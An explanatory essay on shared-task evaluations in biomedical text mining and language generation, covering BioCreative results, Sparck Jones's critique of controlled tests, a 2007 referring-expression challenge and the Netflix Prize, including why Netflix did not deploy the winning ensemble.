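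The rules made this workload heavier than necessary. Each team could submit three runs, so each request drew more than 11 answers on average. Passages could be any length, and many were whole paragraphs. The organisers sped up the work by writing a program that highlighted each passage within its article, and afterwards they recommended limiting teams to one or two runs and shorter passages.

Before the contest, Blaschke and colleagues had planned to measure how much time and money the software could save curators once systems could do the work. The 2004 systems could not yet do the work, and Blaschke, Leon and colleagues called the results promising but still far from what real use required. The curators' months of work produced a large collection of judged passages, which the organisers released for training later systems.

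### The second BioCreative

Forty-four teams from 13 countries took part in BioCreative II, held in 2006 and 2007. *Evaluation of text-mining systems for biology* (Krallinger, Morgan and colleagues, 2008) describes its tasks, two of which closely followed those of the first BioCreative. The organisers replaced the Gene Ontology task with one on protein interactions, which also required systems to extract facts from full articles. The table gives the best F-score for each task except the Gene Ontology task.

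| What the systems did | BioCreative I | BioCreative II |
|---|---|---|
| Find gene and protein names | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| List the identifiers of genes in an abstract | yeast 0.92, fly 0.82, mouse 0.79 | human 0.81 |
| Extract facts from full articles | Gene Ontology passages: 303 correct for 1,076 requests | pairs of interacting proteins: 0.29 |

Name-finding had improved by four or five points. (Krallinger and colleagues give the earlier best score as 0.822, slightly lower than the figure in the original report.) But teams also had 15,000 training sentences instead of 10,000, because the organisers had added the old test set to the training data. The organisers had also corrected some annotations and stopped forcing systems to accept fixed word boundaries, which had caused trouble in 2004. Krallinger and colleagues considered the improvement statistically significant only on the assumption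 that the annotation changes had not affected scores.

The normalisation results are even weaker evidence of progress. Human genes were new to the task, and the best score was about the same as the earlier ones for flies and mice. The organisers concluded that human genes were not much harder to identify. They also acknowledged that the task was artificial, because it counted only human genes, whereas a real system has to tell them from mouse genes with similar names.

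BioCreative's protein-interaction task used articles from MINT and IntAct, two databases that record which proteins physically bind to each other. Systems had to list each pair of proteins for which an article gave experimental evidence of an interaction, along with the proteins' identifiers. The proteins could come from any species, and the best F-score for identifying individual proteins was 0.52, compared with 0.81 for human genes in abstracts.

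A pair is correct only if both of its proteins are. If a system identified each protein correctly 52% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get both right about 27% of the time (0.52 × 0.52). The best of the 16 teams scored 0.29 on pairs, so the difficulty seems to have come more from identifying the proteins than from recognising that they interact.

Systems did much better at an earlier stage of the work, deciding from an abstract whether a paper was worth curating for protein interactions. The best ones scored 0.78, the same as the best result in the similar KDD Cup task for FlyBase five years before, although the two tests used different articles and topics.

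### A cheaper way to judge passages

BioCreative II also required systems to find the passages that best described each interaction, but its organisers did not repeat the mass judging of 2004. Curators at the two databases chose the most informative passage for each interaction as they worked through the test articles, and a program compared the systems' passages with the curators' choices.

Comparing each system's passages with the curator's choices made the scores less trustworthy. The most precise system returned 361 passages, of which 70 matched, and the system with the most matches had 343 out of 7,526. Krallinger and colleagues warn that these figures are artificially low, because some of the other passages were informative too. A paper often states its main result several times, and a system lost marks if it chose a different statement from the curator. In 2004 the curators could accept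 any passage that supported the claim, but they had to read thousands of passages to do so.

### Combining the competitors

After the contest, the organisers combined the submissions. A weighted combination of all 21 name-finding systems reached 0.905, more than three points above the winner, and even the weak systems contributed to the gain. For normalisation, a combination of all the systems reached 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the best single system. Two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time on that task.

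Combining the systems helped because they made different mistakes. The Gene Ontology results had shown a similar pattern in 2004, when most of the correct answers in the first part were each found by only one to three submissions. The losing systems had information that the winner lacked, which a ranking makes easy to overlook. No curator could have run 20 research systems from 20 laboratories, so the organisers helped set up the BioCreative MetaServer, hosted by the Spanish National Cancer Research Centre. It sent abstracts to several participants' systems over the internet and returned their combined annotations.

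### From gene names to medical questions

Later editions covered more subjects and paid more attention to users. BioCreative III, in 2010, included an interactive demonstration task on indexing genes, according to the task list on the BioCreative site, and a 2012 workshop had tracks on choosing papers, curators' workflows and interactive tools. BioCreative IV, in 2013, returned to the Gene Ontology with better training data and asked developers to make their programs work together. The fifth edition had a task on relations between chemicals and diseases. An extra event in Barcelona in April 2017 addressed some of the main barriers to the adoption of text-mining tools, according to the *Proceedings of the BioCreative V.5 Challenge Evaluation Workshop*. The series was then 13 years old, and getting people to use the software was still a problem. BioCreative IX, in 2025, included MedHopQA, a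 test of medical questions that take more than one step to answer.

### What the reviewers concluded

Hirschman and colleagues proposed in 2005 that evaluations should themselves be evaluated. They asked whether an evaluation attracted good researchers from different backgrounds, set tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, and raised interesting research questions. They also asked whether users cared about the application, whether the data were good, plentiful and available afterwards, and whether people would want to repeat the exercise. They called the first BioCreative a major success on every count.

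The Gene Ontology task does well by these lenient criteria, because the problem was interesting, curators cared about it and the data were useful later. But the criterion about users concerns only the choice of problem, so a contest can satisfy it without producing anything a curator would use.

Chung-Chi Huang and Zhiyong Lu surveyed the field's contests from 2002 to 2014 in *Community challenges in biomedical text mining over 10 years: success, failure and the future* (2015). They start from the premise that competitions are an effective way to improve the state of the art, citing the success of CASP. They classify the tasks by language problem and biomedical use, and count end users among the stakeholders. They also weigh the challenges' overall contributions against their limitations and the difficulties of running them. But a survey of past contests cannot by itself show that competitions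 are effective, because it has no similar field without contests for comparison.

For clinical text, the main obstacle was access to data. Because of patient privacy, researchers in different places rarely worked on the same records. Wendy Chapman and colleagues discussed the problem in a 2011 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. According to HealthExec's summary, *JAMIA: Creative solutions needed to overcome NLP barriers*, annotated collections were small and specific to the laboratory that made them. Programs that did the same job could not be exchanged or compared without a lot of conversion work.

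The reviewers saw shared tasks as a partial solution. The i2b2 challenges on clinical records gave participants annotated data and a common format for input and output, and opened the data to other researchers a year later. The organisers also reused the records from year to year, adding new layers of annotation. This saved work and let researchers study several problems in the same text, but it also meant that successive contests tested systems on the same limited set of records.

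*Advancing Chinese biomedical text mining with community challenges* covers 39 tasks from six Chinese series between 2017 and 2023, ranging from named entity recognition to the evaluation of large language models, and compares them with similar tasks in English. Its section on benefits, *The Impact of Community Challenges on Biomedical Text Mining Research*, mentions collaboration, the training of researchers, the later reuse of data and the part that companies play in running tasks.

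The criticisms in *Limitations of Current Biomedical Text Mining Community Challenges* are more serious. The data represent medical practice poorly, and organisers often close them to outsiders after the contest. Participants' systems show little innovation, other researchers have trouble reproducing the results, and a gap remains between the tasks and clinicians' needs. Closing the data undermines one of the main benefits of a shared task, a collection that others can reuse. It also makes results harder to reproduce, because later researchers can't rerun a system on the original test.

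### Where they agree

The reviewers all value the shared data. Before BioCreative and i2b2, a small group without access to curators or hospital records had little to work with. Afterwards, it could download thousands of annotated sentences or apply for a set of clinical notes. The data are useful regardless of who won or whether the ranking was reliable, but only if researchers can get them. On access, i2b2, which opened its data after a year, did better than the Chinese contests that closed theirs.

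They also agree that contests leave important problems unsolved. Chapman and colleagues called for solutions besides shared tasks, and the Chinese review found a gap between the tasks and the clinic. BioCreative's own organisers also found the Gene Ontology systems unready for use in 2004, and in 2008 they called their normalisation task artificial.

Several of these reviewers run challenges themselves. Lu was one of the organisers of BioCreative V's task on chemicals and diseases. Chapman's co-authors included Lynette Hirschman and Özlem Uzuner, who led the i2b2 challenges. The author notes to *Text mining for biology*, a collection of scientists' opinions, describe Hirschman and Valencia as founders of BioCreative and Martin Krallinger as a co-organiser. All three also wrote the reports that assessed its results. They are well placed to know what went wrong in the annotation and scoring,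 and they reported a good deal of it. However, the field has heard mainly from organisers about whether the contests were worth holding.

### The data and tools that remained

The sentences from the first gene-name task were reused most directly. They became the training data for BioCreative II, where 21 teams used them. Reuse also gave the organisers a reason to correct the annotations, which they might not have done if nobody had needed the collection again.

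More than 30 teams submitted final results to the BioNLP Shared Tasks of 2009 and 2011. According to NaCTeM's *Evaluation*, a page from the UK's National Centre for Text Mining, the data later became the basis for numerous studies, publicly released extraction systems and further data sets. These later users had no ranking to win, so their choice is some evidence that the data were valuable. They may also have lacked alternatives, because new annotation is expensive.

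The BioCreative MetaServer let outsiders obtain results from systems that might otherwise have stayed in the laboratories that built them. BioCreative IV promoted BioC, a simple file format for texts and annotations, with code for reading and writing it in several programming languages. BioC saved developers some of the work of adapting their programs to a confusing variety of formats, regardless of which system performed best.

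An old data set can also preserve mistakes. The 2004 JNLPBA contest left a widely known collection of biological names, which researchers later revisited as an example of the problems in early annotation. They made its annotations more consistent, then measured how the revision affected systems' scores.

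## The case that controlled tests mislead research

The Gene Ontology task of 2004 went badly partly because of problems its organisers could hope to fix, such as unsuitable training data. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge researcher in information retrieval, had already argued that even a well-run test can mislead, because organisers can only score many systems in the same way if they leave out most of what happens when people use them. *Automatic language and information processing* (Sparck Jones, 2001) applied this argument to six kinds of software that US government programmes had evaluated, including search, speech recognition and information extraction.

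### Sparck Jones's argument

She nonetheless saw value in shared tasks. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of one of her talks, reports that she called TREC a "virtuous circle". Each new team enlarged the pool of judged documents and gave the others more methods to compare, which attracted further teams. She thought the gains far outweighed the losses. Her 2001 paper also credits the government evaluations with much better speech recognition and with useful tools such as MUC's name recognisers.

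Her objection depends on the difference between a system's internal objective, which is what it has to compute, and its external function, which is what it does for somebody in a particular setting. In document search, the objective might be to select the right terms to represent a text, while the function is to give users the documents they need. Intrinsic evaluation tests the objective and extrinsic evaluation tests the function. An intrinsic test of translation software measures the quality of the translation, while an extrinsic one might measure how easily an editor can correct it.

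Her argument runs as follows:

1. A controlled test needs a core task that organisers can score without watching anyone use the system.
2. To decide what counts as a correct answer, organisers must assume something about what people will do with the output.
3. They seldom state this assumption, and the test cannot check it, because real use is not part of the test.
4. The core makes up a large part of some jobs and a small part of others, but similar-looking scores hide the difference.

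A better score therefore shows that a system has improved at the core task, but the system may not have become more useful. Sparck Jones thought researchers had stopped asking whether it had.

In her search example, someone is looking for documents on modern laser printing. One system returns an article on lasers in fifth place and an article on printing in tenth. Another system swaps them. Each article has a relevant paragraph, and the two paragraphs say much the same thing. Both systems get the same score for their first ten results, because the assessors judge each document separately. But a reader who has seen one article already knows most of what the other says, and may now want something different.

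The number of wrong words may matter little to the user, even in speech recognition, which seems to suit a controlled test better because organisers can check the output against a correct transcript. Suppose a caller who wants Sunday trains asks for trains after six, and the system recognises only "trains". It asks what the caller wants to know, the caller says "Trains after six on Sundays", and the system gives the times. If it had recognised every word of the first question, the caller would still have had to ask about Sundays, so the conversation would have taken the same number of turns.

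The argument is strongest for information extraction, because a text has no natural set of facts to extract. In another of her examples, the packaging firm BoxCo is to merge with Bags Inc and enter its Japanese market. A system could record that BoxCo will sell in Japan, or that both companies will. Either would do for a service that alerts analysts to news, but the choice could matter a great deal in a formal database. The MUC answer keys required one particular answer without specifying what the information was for. She thought this helped explain why systems did well on names, where people mostly agree on the answer, and worse on coreference, where they do not.

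Defenders of controlled tests can reply that a system is no use to anyone if its core technology fails. Sparck Jones accepted this and wanted tests of core technology to continue. She also acknowledged that some components, such as programs that analyse grammar, have no direct users and need artificial tests. She objected to the balance, especially in search, where she thought the core technology was already respectable and performance had levelled off.

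Organisers can also bring users into a shared task. A US test of summarisation measured whether summaries helped people judge which documents were relevant, sort them into categories and answer questions. One critic of controlled tests welcomed the involvement of users but thought that judging relevance and sorting documents demanded little of the summaries. Her examples are invented, so they show how a score can fail to reflect usefulness but not how often that happens.

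### A high score and slow readers

A real example comes from a 2007 competition in natural language generation, the branch of the field that builds software to write text. Belz and Gatt (2007), in *The Attribute Selection for GRE Challenge*, describe the task. A system received data on seven pictured objects or people and had to choose the attributes that would identify one of them, such as its type, colour and size. One measure was how closely its choices matched those in descriptions that people had written. It used the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

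Dice = 2 × (attributes in both sets) / (attributes in system's set + attributes in person's set)

If a person mentioned type, colour and size, and the system chose only type and colour, the score would be (2 × 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.80.

A system called IS-FBN, from the University of Stuttgart, came first of 22 with an average of 0.77. Its developers had built it around the measure. The system compared possible sets of attributes with the human descriptions in its data and chose the set with the highest Dice score.

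The organisers then tested 15 of the systems on readers. A simple program turned the chosen attributes into phrases, and 30 people clicked on the picture they thought each phrase described. They took 3.57 seconds on average with IS-FBN's descriptions, 42% longer than with the fastest system's. They were slower with only one other system, a faulty entry from the same team. The fastest system's Dice score was 0.66, which was not significantly different statistically from IS-FBN's, so the scores gave no reliable reason to prefer either system.

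*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) reports a second experiment that timed reading the description and finding the picture separately. Readers were slowest at both with IS-FBN's descriptions. The program that turned attributes into words may have made some descriptions clumsy, but every system's output went through the same program. IS-FBN met its internal objective of choosing attributes as people do, but it did poorly at its external function of helping a reader find the object.

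### Progress, adequacy and diagnosis

Whether such a score misleads depends on what people use it to claim. Sundheim and Chinchor distinguished three purposes of evaluation, crediting the distinction to Henry Thompson and Margaret King, and considered how well MUC served each.

| Purpose | Question | What a MUC score could support |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | How close is the system to a desired level of performance? | Comparisons with other systems and with human analysts on the same task, and rougher comparisons with earlier years |
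| Adequacy | Will the system do what a particular customer needs, how well, and at what cost? | Very little without a further test in the customer's setting |
| Diagnosis | Where does the system fail, and why? | How much information was missing, wrong or superfluous, but not the reason |

MUC mainly measured progress, although the changes from one conference to the next made comparisons over time imprecise.

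The tests were a poor guide to whether a system was good enough for practical use, partly because systems had to work without human help. In a real office, an analyst might check the output, and a system with mediocre scores could still save time. The organisers tried to accommodate customers by letting them vary the weight given to missing and superfluous information, but later found that customers wanted a simpler measure that treated both errors equally.

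The organisers tried to isolate particular language problems for diagnosis by selecting examples from the main test. In MUC-3 they chose descriptions placed next to a name, and in MUC-4 they chose links across sentences. The results only partly matched expectations, because there were too few examples and too many uncontrolled differences between them. Sundheim and Chinchor concluded that such tests needed to be designed separately. They also thought MUC's results had worked well for researchers but were less useful to onlookers and potential buyers.

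By this standard, IS-FBN's first place is modest evidence of progress in imitating human descriptions. It becomes misleading when somebody treats it as evidence that the system is adequate for readers.

### The dispute over language generation

The 2007 competition was the first shared task in language generation, and researchers in the field had argued about whether to hold one. Belz and Kilgarriff (2006) made the case for it in *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT*. They described a small, shrinking field whose groups did not build on one another's results. They cited Sparck Jones, who had written in 1981 that search researchers could not build on earlier work because they had no agreed way to describe and evaluate systems. They argued that shared tasks had since helped researchers in search and other fields make progress together, and had drawn in new people.

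Belz and Kilgarriff also drew lessons from failures. Parsing researchers had adopted a measure called PARSEVAL without setting up a regular event or a committee to revise it, so they had no organised way to replace it when they lost faith in it. A semantic evaluation planned in 1994 never took place because it was too ambitious and the participants could not agree. Belz and Kilgarriff therefore recommended starting with a simple task and changing it as its limits became clear. They conceded that a test becomes irrelevant if its organisers choose the wrong context or do not update it when the outside world changes.

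Scott and Moore gave eight reasons for caution in *An NLG evaluation competition* (2006). They presented a shorter version the following April at a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, where supporters and sceptics debated the question. Several replies appear in the position papers of the *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2007).

One of their main objections was that generation is not a single task. Existing systems drafted weather reports, wrote letters, captioned diagrams and answered questions in conversation. Each system mainly had to suit its own purpose, so comparing their output made little sense. In her workshop paper, Anja Belz replied that organisers should test the components that many systems share, such as the one that chooses how to refer to an object. The sceptics doubted that systems really shared such components. In the workshop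 report, *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Dale and White, 2007), a group that included Scott argued that even the choice of words depends on the purpose of the text. A reader who has to identify an object needs different wording from one who has to remember a passage. This extends Sparck Jones's point about hidden context from whole systems to their parts.

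The sceptics also asked what input the systems would start from. To write a stock market report, one group might begin with raw prices and another with a list of significant events that a separate program had found. Belz and Kilgarriff had proposed using naturally occurring data, such as a series of measurements, and letting each team represent them in its own way. Scott and Moore pointed out in their workshop version that a good analysis of the data could then improve the text, even though some researchers did not regard that analysis as part of generation.

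They were just as doubtful about automatic measures. For several years, machine translation researchers had been able to claim progress simply by reporting a higher BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Recent papers had found that BLEU did not agree well with people's judgements of high-quality text. Reiter and Belz (2006) answered this objection well in *GENEVAL* by proposing shared tasks mainly to test the measures. Several measures would be applied to the same systems to see whether their results agreed. This would show when a quick comparison could replace a large user study, which might take more than a year and cost over $100,000.

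The most serious worry was that contests would stifle new ideas. Scott and Moore said that agreeing on an input format would limit the theories anyone could test. Kathleen McCoy argued in a workshop paper that contests had already stifled new ideas in summarisation. The measures used there favoured copying sentences from the source over writing new ones, and researchers who took another approach found it hard to publish. Ehud Reiter, who supported trying shared tasks, reported a similar complaint from colleagues in search. They thought TREC had led academics to neglect methods that did not fit its tasks, such as Google's ranking of web pages.

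Belz replied that the risk was small because events that fail to inspire people tend to disappear quietly. This does not fully answer McCoy, who worried about a popular contest that also influences what reviewers accept. Reiter's suggestion to hold one-off events rather than an annual series would protect better against that risk, but it would lose some of the continuity that Belz and Kilgarriff valued.

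The two sides also disagreed about cost. Scott and Moore cited DARPA's Communicator programme, a large and expensive evaluation of nine dialogue systems. They said many thought the field had learned almost nothing from it. Belz pointed to successful evaluation series that ran on very little money. Barbara Di Eugenio, another workshop participant, had seen a volunteer effort to standardise dialogue annotation fade away because nobody could keep it up in their spare time.

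### What happened next

In an anonymous poll at the start of the workshop, participants were about evenly divided on whether a shared task was a good idea. Dale and White report much the same split at the end of the first day, although some people had changed their minds. The supporters went ahead, and the 2007 competition attracted six teams, the minimum Reiter had hoped for. Its organisers answered some of the criticisms by using five measures, two of them based on readers' performance, and by playing down the competitive side.

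The results supported the sceptics' doubts about automatic measures. Across the 15 systems tested on readers, Belz and Gatt found no sign that readers identified what was described faster or more accurately when a system's descriptions were more like human ones. On one measure borrowed from machine translation, better scores went with slower reading. Fifteen systems are too few to rule out a weak relationship. But researchers could make the comparison only because the competition had produced 15 systems for the same task, as Reiter and Belz had wanted.

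In 2008, three teams entered another competition, described in Belz, Kow and colleagues' *The GREC Challenge*, on how to refer to the main subject of a Wikipedia text. By 2009 there were three sets of tasks and an annual event, according to Gatt's *Call for Papers* (2009). One set, GIVE, came from a proposal at the Arlington workshop to have a person follow a system's instructions through a virtual world. Its designers planned to measure whether people completed the task and how long they took, so the score would partly reflect how well the instructions worked.

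Measuring the quality of output remained a problem. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, discuss a study in which people's ratings did not distinguish the output of the best neural systems from that of a simple rule-based one. They suspect the cause is relying only on ratings, and propose also giving readers tasks to perform.

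### The claims in dispute

Supporters and sceptics of shared tasks disagree on questions that evidence could settle. Supporters hold that the tasks speed up a field's progress, while sceptics such as Scott and Moore think the effort may be wasted. Sceptics also claim that contests push researchers towards methods that suit the measure and away from better ideas that score badly at first. Supporters expect the better system in a test to remain better on new data, but sceptics expect some of its advantage to come from fitting the test. The two sides also disagree about whether a higher score means that a system helps its users work faster or better, or even that anyone will use it. Netflix, for example, did not use the system that won its prize.

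## The Netflix Prize: a target met and a winning system not used

The Netflix Prize was a corporate contest in predicting film ratings from numbers rather than text, but it is the usual example of how improving a score can fail to serve the score's purpose. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered teams $1 million for predicting ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. One team won, but Netflix did not use the winning system, even though the company had chosen the target, had paid for the result and had a strong commercial reason to use it.

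Netflix was then renting out DVDs by post. Members rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used the ratings to suggest other films. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) explains that the company expected members to enjoy their films more and keep subscribing longer if Cinematch predicted their tastes better. Researchers had published many other prediction methods but had tested them on a few million ratings at most, while Netflix had about a billion. Gibson Biddle, a former head of product at Netflix, recalls in *A Brief History of Netflix Personalization* that only one engineer was working on the algorithm. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a contest.

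### The data and the hidden halves

Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 members had given to 17,770 films. A table with a row for each member and a column for each film would have about 8.5 billion cells, almost 99% of them empty. The data fitted in the memory of an ordinary laptop, so almost anyone could compete.

Netflix held back some of each member's most recent ratings, up to nine per person, because it wanted to predict future ratings from past ones. It divided these at random into three sets. It published the probe set with its ratings so that teams could test their own systems. The other two, the quiz set and the test set, were the two halves of the qualifying set, which contained 2,817,131 pairs of members and films without their ratings. Teams had to predict a rating for every pair without knowing which half it belonged to. The public leaderboard showed each team's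 RMSE on the quiz set, while the secret scores on the test set decided the prize.

The split protected the contest against teams that learned the answers from the leaderboard. Suppose a team resubmits its predictions after raising one group by half a star. If its error falls, the true ratings in that group are higher on average than the team had predicted, and the size of the change shows by how much. By repeating this with other groups, a team could fit its predictions to the quiz answers without learning anything about people's tastes. Netflix slowed this down by scoring each team at most once a day. The test half made it pointless, because a team that had only learned the quiz answers would do worse on ratings for which it had never seen a score.

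Netflix also wanted the methods published, unlike many companies that run contests. It offered a yearly Progress Prize of $50,000 for the best result that improved on the previous year's by at least 1%, and required winners to describe their systems in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

### What 10% meant

A very simple system, which predicts every film's average rating, had an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz half. Cinematch scored 0.9514 there and 0.9525 on the test half. To win, a team needed 0.8572 or lower on the test half, a tenth below Cinematch. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, give the winner's test score as 0.8567. The improvement was therefore:

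(0.9525 − 0.8567) / 0.9525 = 0.1006, or 10.06%

In absolute terms, the RMSE fell by slightly less than a tenth of a star.

Almost all of the winners' improvement held up on the hidden test half. They scored 0.0013 worse there than on the quiz half, but Cinematch, which nobody had tuned on the leaderboard, also scored 0.0011 worse. Nearly three years of public feedback had therefore inflated the winners' quiz score by only about 0.0002. Both halves came from the same members and the same period, so this comparison does not show how the system would have done on other data.

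### Matrix factorisation

Some differences between ratings have little to do with individual taste. Most people rate good films higher, and some people rate more harshly than others. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, gives the example of predicting how a critical viewer called Joe would rate *Titanic*. If the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less, the baseline prediction is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

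Matrix factorisation, the most successful single method of the contest, adds taste to this baseline. It gives each film and each member a short list of numbers, called factors. A film's numbers describe how much it has of certain traits, and a member's numbers describe how much that person likes or dislikes them. The predicted rating is:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + (pᵤ₁ × qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂ × qᵢ₂ + …)

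μ is the overall average, bᵤ is the member's tendency to rate high or low, and bᵢ is the film's tendency to be rated high or low. The p's are the member's factors and the q's are the film's. Suppose there are two factors, which happen to correspond to romance and spectacle. *Titanic* has 0.9 for romance and 0.6 for spectacle, while Joe has −0.8 and 0.5. The products add up to (−0.8 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = −0.42, so the prediction falls from 3.9 stars to 3.48.

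Nobody specifies what the factors mean. The program starts with arbitrary values, goes through the known ratings, and after each one adjusts the member's and the film's numbers slightly to reduce the error. A penalty on large values makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in a few ratings. Some of the resulting factors are easy to recognise, while others correspond to nothing a person could name. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) describes one of the recognisable factors, which has the *American Pie* comedies at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other.

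The method suits a nearly empty table. With 40 factors, a model needs about 20 million numbers to describe all the members and films, far fewer than the table's 8.5 billion cells. The model can also predict Joe's rating of a film that nobody with his exact tastes has seen, because it learns the film's factors from all of its ratings.

Brandyn Webb, a contestant who called himself Simon Funk, explained a simple way to do this on his website early in the contest. His system scored 0.8914 on the quiz half, a 6.3% improvement on Cinematch, and other teams built on his method.

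### Why blending lowers the error

Matrix factorisation captures broad tastes but is poor at detecting close links between a few films, such as the three parts of *The Lord of the Rings*. Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a rating from the person's ratings of similar films, are good at this but make less use of the person's other ratings. A blend of the two can therefore do better than either, as with the combined BioCreative systems.

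Suppose one model predicts 3.4 stars for a film and another predicts 4.4. If the true rating is 4, the average of 3.9 is closer than either prediction. The errors don't always fall on opposite sides, but for two equally accurate models the general result is:

RMSE of the average = RMSE of each model × √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If both models always make the same errors, ρ is 1 and averaging them does not reduce the error. If each model has an RMSE of 0.90 and ρ is 0.9, averaging them lowers the RMSE to about 0.877, a small gain but a valuable one in this contest.

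Figures from the contest fit this pattern. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), a Netflix employee's account of the company's recommendation system, reports that matrix factorisation scored 0.8914 and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, scored 0.8990. A weighted sum of their predictions scored about 0.88. If the weights were equal, the two models' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.93. Blending helped even though the models were wrong about mostly the same ratings.

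A model can therefore be worth adding even if it is bad. Sill's favourite example was a model that predicted ratings only from the day of the week, since people rated films slightly lower on Mondays. It performed terribly alone, but it could improve a blend in which no other model used that information.

The eventual winners took this further. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain that they trained their models one after another and stopped training each when it contributed most to the blend. They often trained a model past the point at which it was most accurate by itself, because this improved the combined predictions.

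### From 107 results to hundreds of models

BellKor, a team from AT&T Labs, won the first Progress Prize in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%. Its entry combined 107 sets of predictions, many from variations on the same few methods, and took more than 2,000 hours of work. Bell and colleagues, including the team's three members, said that relatively few methods had produced most of the gain. They thought a practical system needed only a few well-chosen methods and that the rest were mainly useful for winning competitions.

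The table shows how the RMSE on the quiz half fell as systems became more elaborate.

| System | Quiz RMSE |
|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.8914 |
| Matrix factorisation and a restricted Boltzmann machine | about 0.88 |
| BellKor's 107-result blend, 2007 | 0.8712 |
| Progress Prize winner, 2008 | 0.8616 |
| Grand Prize winner, 2009 | 0.8554 |

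The blend of two methods had already achieved about three-quarters of the final winner's improvement over Cinematch. The last quarter took hundreds of models, but some of this complexity was not needed for accuracy. Sill reports that two contestants from Quebec, Martin Chabbert and Martin Piotte, later built a single model that scored 0.8713, practically the same as the whole 2007 blend. They could do this partly because contestants had by then learned which patterns in the data mattered.

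### A tie after nearly three years

Progress slowed so much that teams began to merge. On 26 June 2009, BellKor and two other groups, working together as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed the 10% mark on the quiz half with a score of 0.8558. Under the rules, everyone else then had a month to beat them.

Their rivals also joined forces. By July about 30 people on several continents, including Sill, had formed a team called The Ensemble. They combined thousands of models through successive rounds of blending. The rules required the winners to reconstruct their method, and Sill worried that the team might not be able to. They kept the team's existence secret until the day before the deadline, then took first place with a score of 0.8554. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos matched that score with 20 minutes left. The Ensemble submitted a result of 0.8553 in the final minutes and finished at the top of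 the leaderboard.

But the leaderboard showed only the quiz half. On the test half, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had an RMSE of 0.856704 and The Ensemble had 0.856714. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the two teams tied at 0.8567. Ties went to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted 20 minutes before The Ensemble, received the $1 million in September.

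The contest attracted 40,000 teams from 186 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Netflix awards 1m prize to recommendation wizards* (2009). Sill counts 5,169, apparently including only teams that submitted predictions.

### What Netflix used

FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) and Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* made the outcome widely known. Both titles are accurate about the final ensemble, but Netflix did use other work from the contest, as Techdirt's article makes clear. The story is often retold incorrectly as a claim that Netflix used nothing from it.

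According to Amatriain, Netflix examined BellKor's 2007 entry and picked out the two methods that performed best, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Neither was ready for use, because the contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix by then had more than 5 billion, and the programs could not adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix's engineers solved these problems and put both methods into production. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) confirms that, nine years after the contest began, the company was still using algorithms from it to predict ratings.

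Netflix also evaluated some of the new methods in the 2009 ensemble. Amatriain says the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work needed to run them. A system with two methods had already delivered most of the improvement, and Netflix would have had to adapt each further model to billions of ratings and maintain it.

Sill gives a more favourable account, saying that Netflix had adopted many of the winning techniques by 2010 and that customers had become more loyal as a result. He gives no figures for this, and loyalty could have risen for other reasons. The accounts are compatible on the techniques, because the winning ensemble also included matrix factorisation and restricted Boltzmann machines.

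According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, the contest was not a failure, since it brought Netflix publicity and useful advice almost at once. The notes add that it gave independent evidence that restricted Boltzmann machines worked, which some researchers had doubted. The methods that Netflix is known to have deployed came from the 2007 entry, which cost the company far less than the final one, even with its $50,000 Progress Prize.

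### Predicted stars and what people watch

Netflix's other reason for not using the final ensemble was that its business had changed. It introduced streaming in 2007, while the contest was running. When it posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that someone had watched a film. With streaming, the company could see what people played, when, and whether they stopped halfway, so it no longer depended on predicting how many stars they would give.

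The main problem became choosing a few titles to show and putting them in a good order. As a simple example, Amatriain describes this formula for ranking:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from data on what people chose, and b is a constant. The prediction that the contestants spent three years improving is only one part of this score, and Netflix later added many other parts.

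A lower RMSE does not guarantee a better order either. Suppose a member would give one film 5 stars and another 4. A system that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 has an RMSE of about 0.55 but puts the wrong film first, while a system that predicts 4 and 3 has an RMSE of 1 but gets the order right. Over many films, accurate predictions usually improve ranking, but the contest gave no separate credit for good ranking.

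Koren's results contain an even clearer case. He improved the baseline, the part of the prediction that ignores a person's particular tastes, by allowing for changes over time and for how many films the person had rated that day. It scored 0.9278, comfortably better than Cinematch, a working recommendation system, and would have ranked above it on the leaderboard. Koren points out that such a baseline can't make personal recommendations, however accurate it is, because it contains no information about which kinds of film a member prefers.

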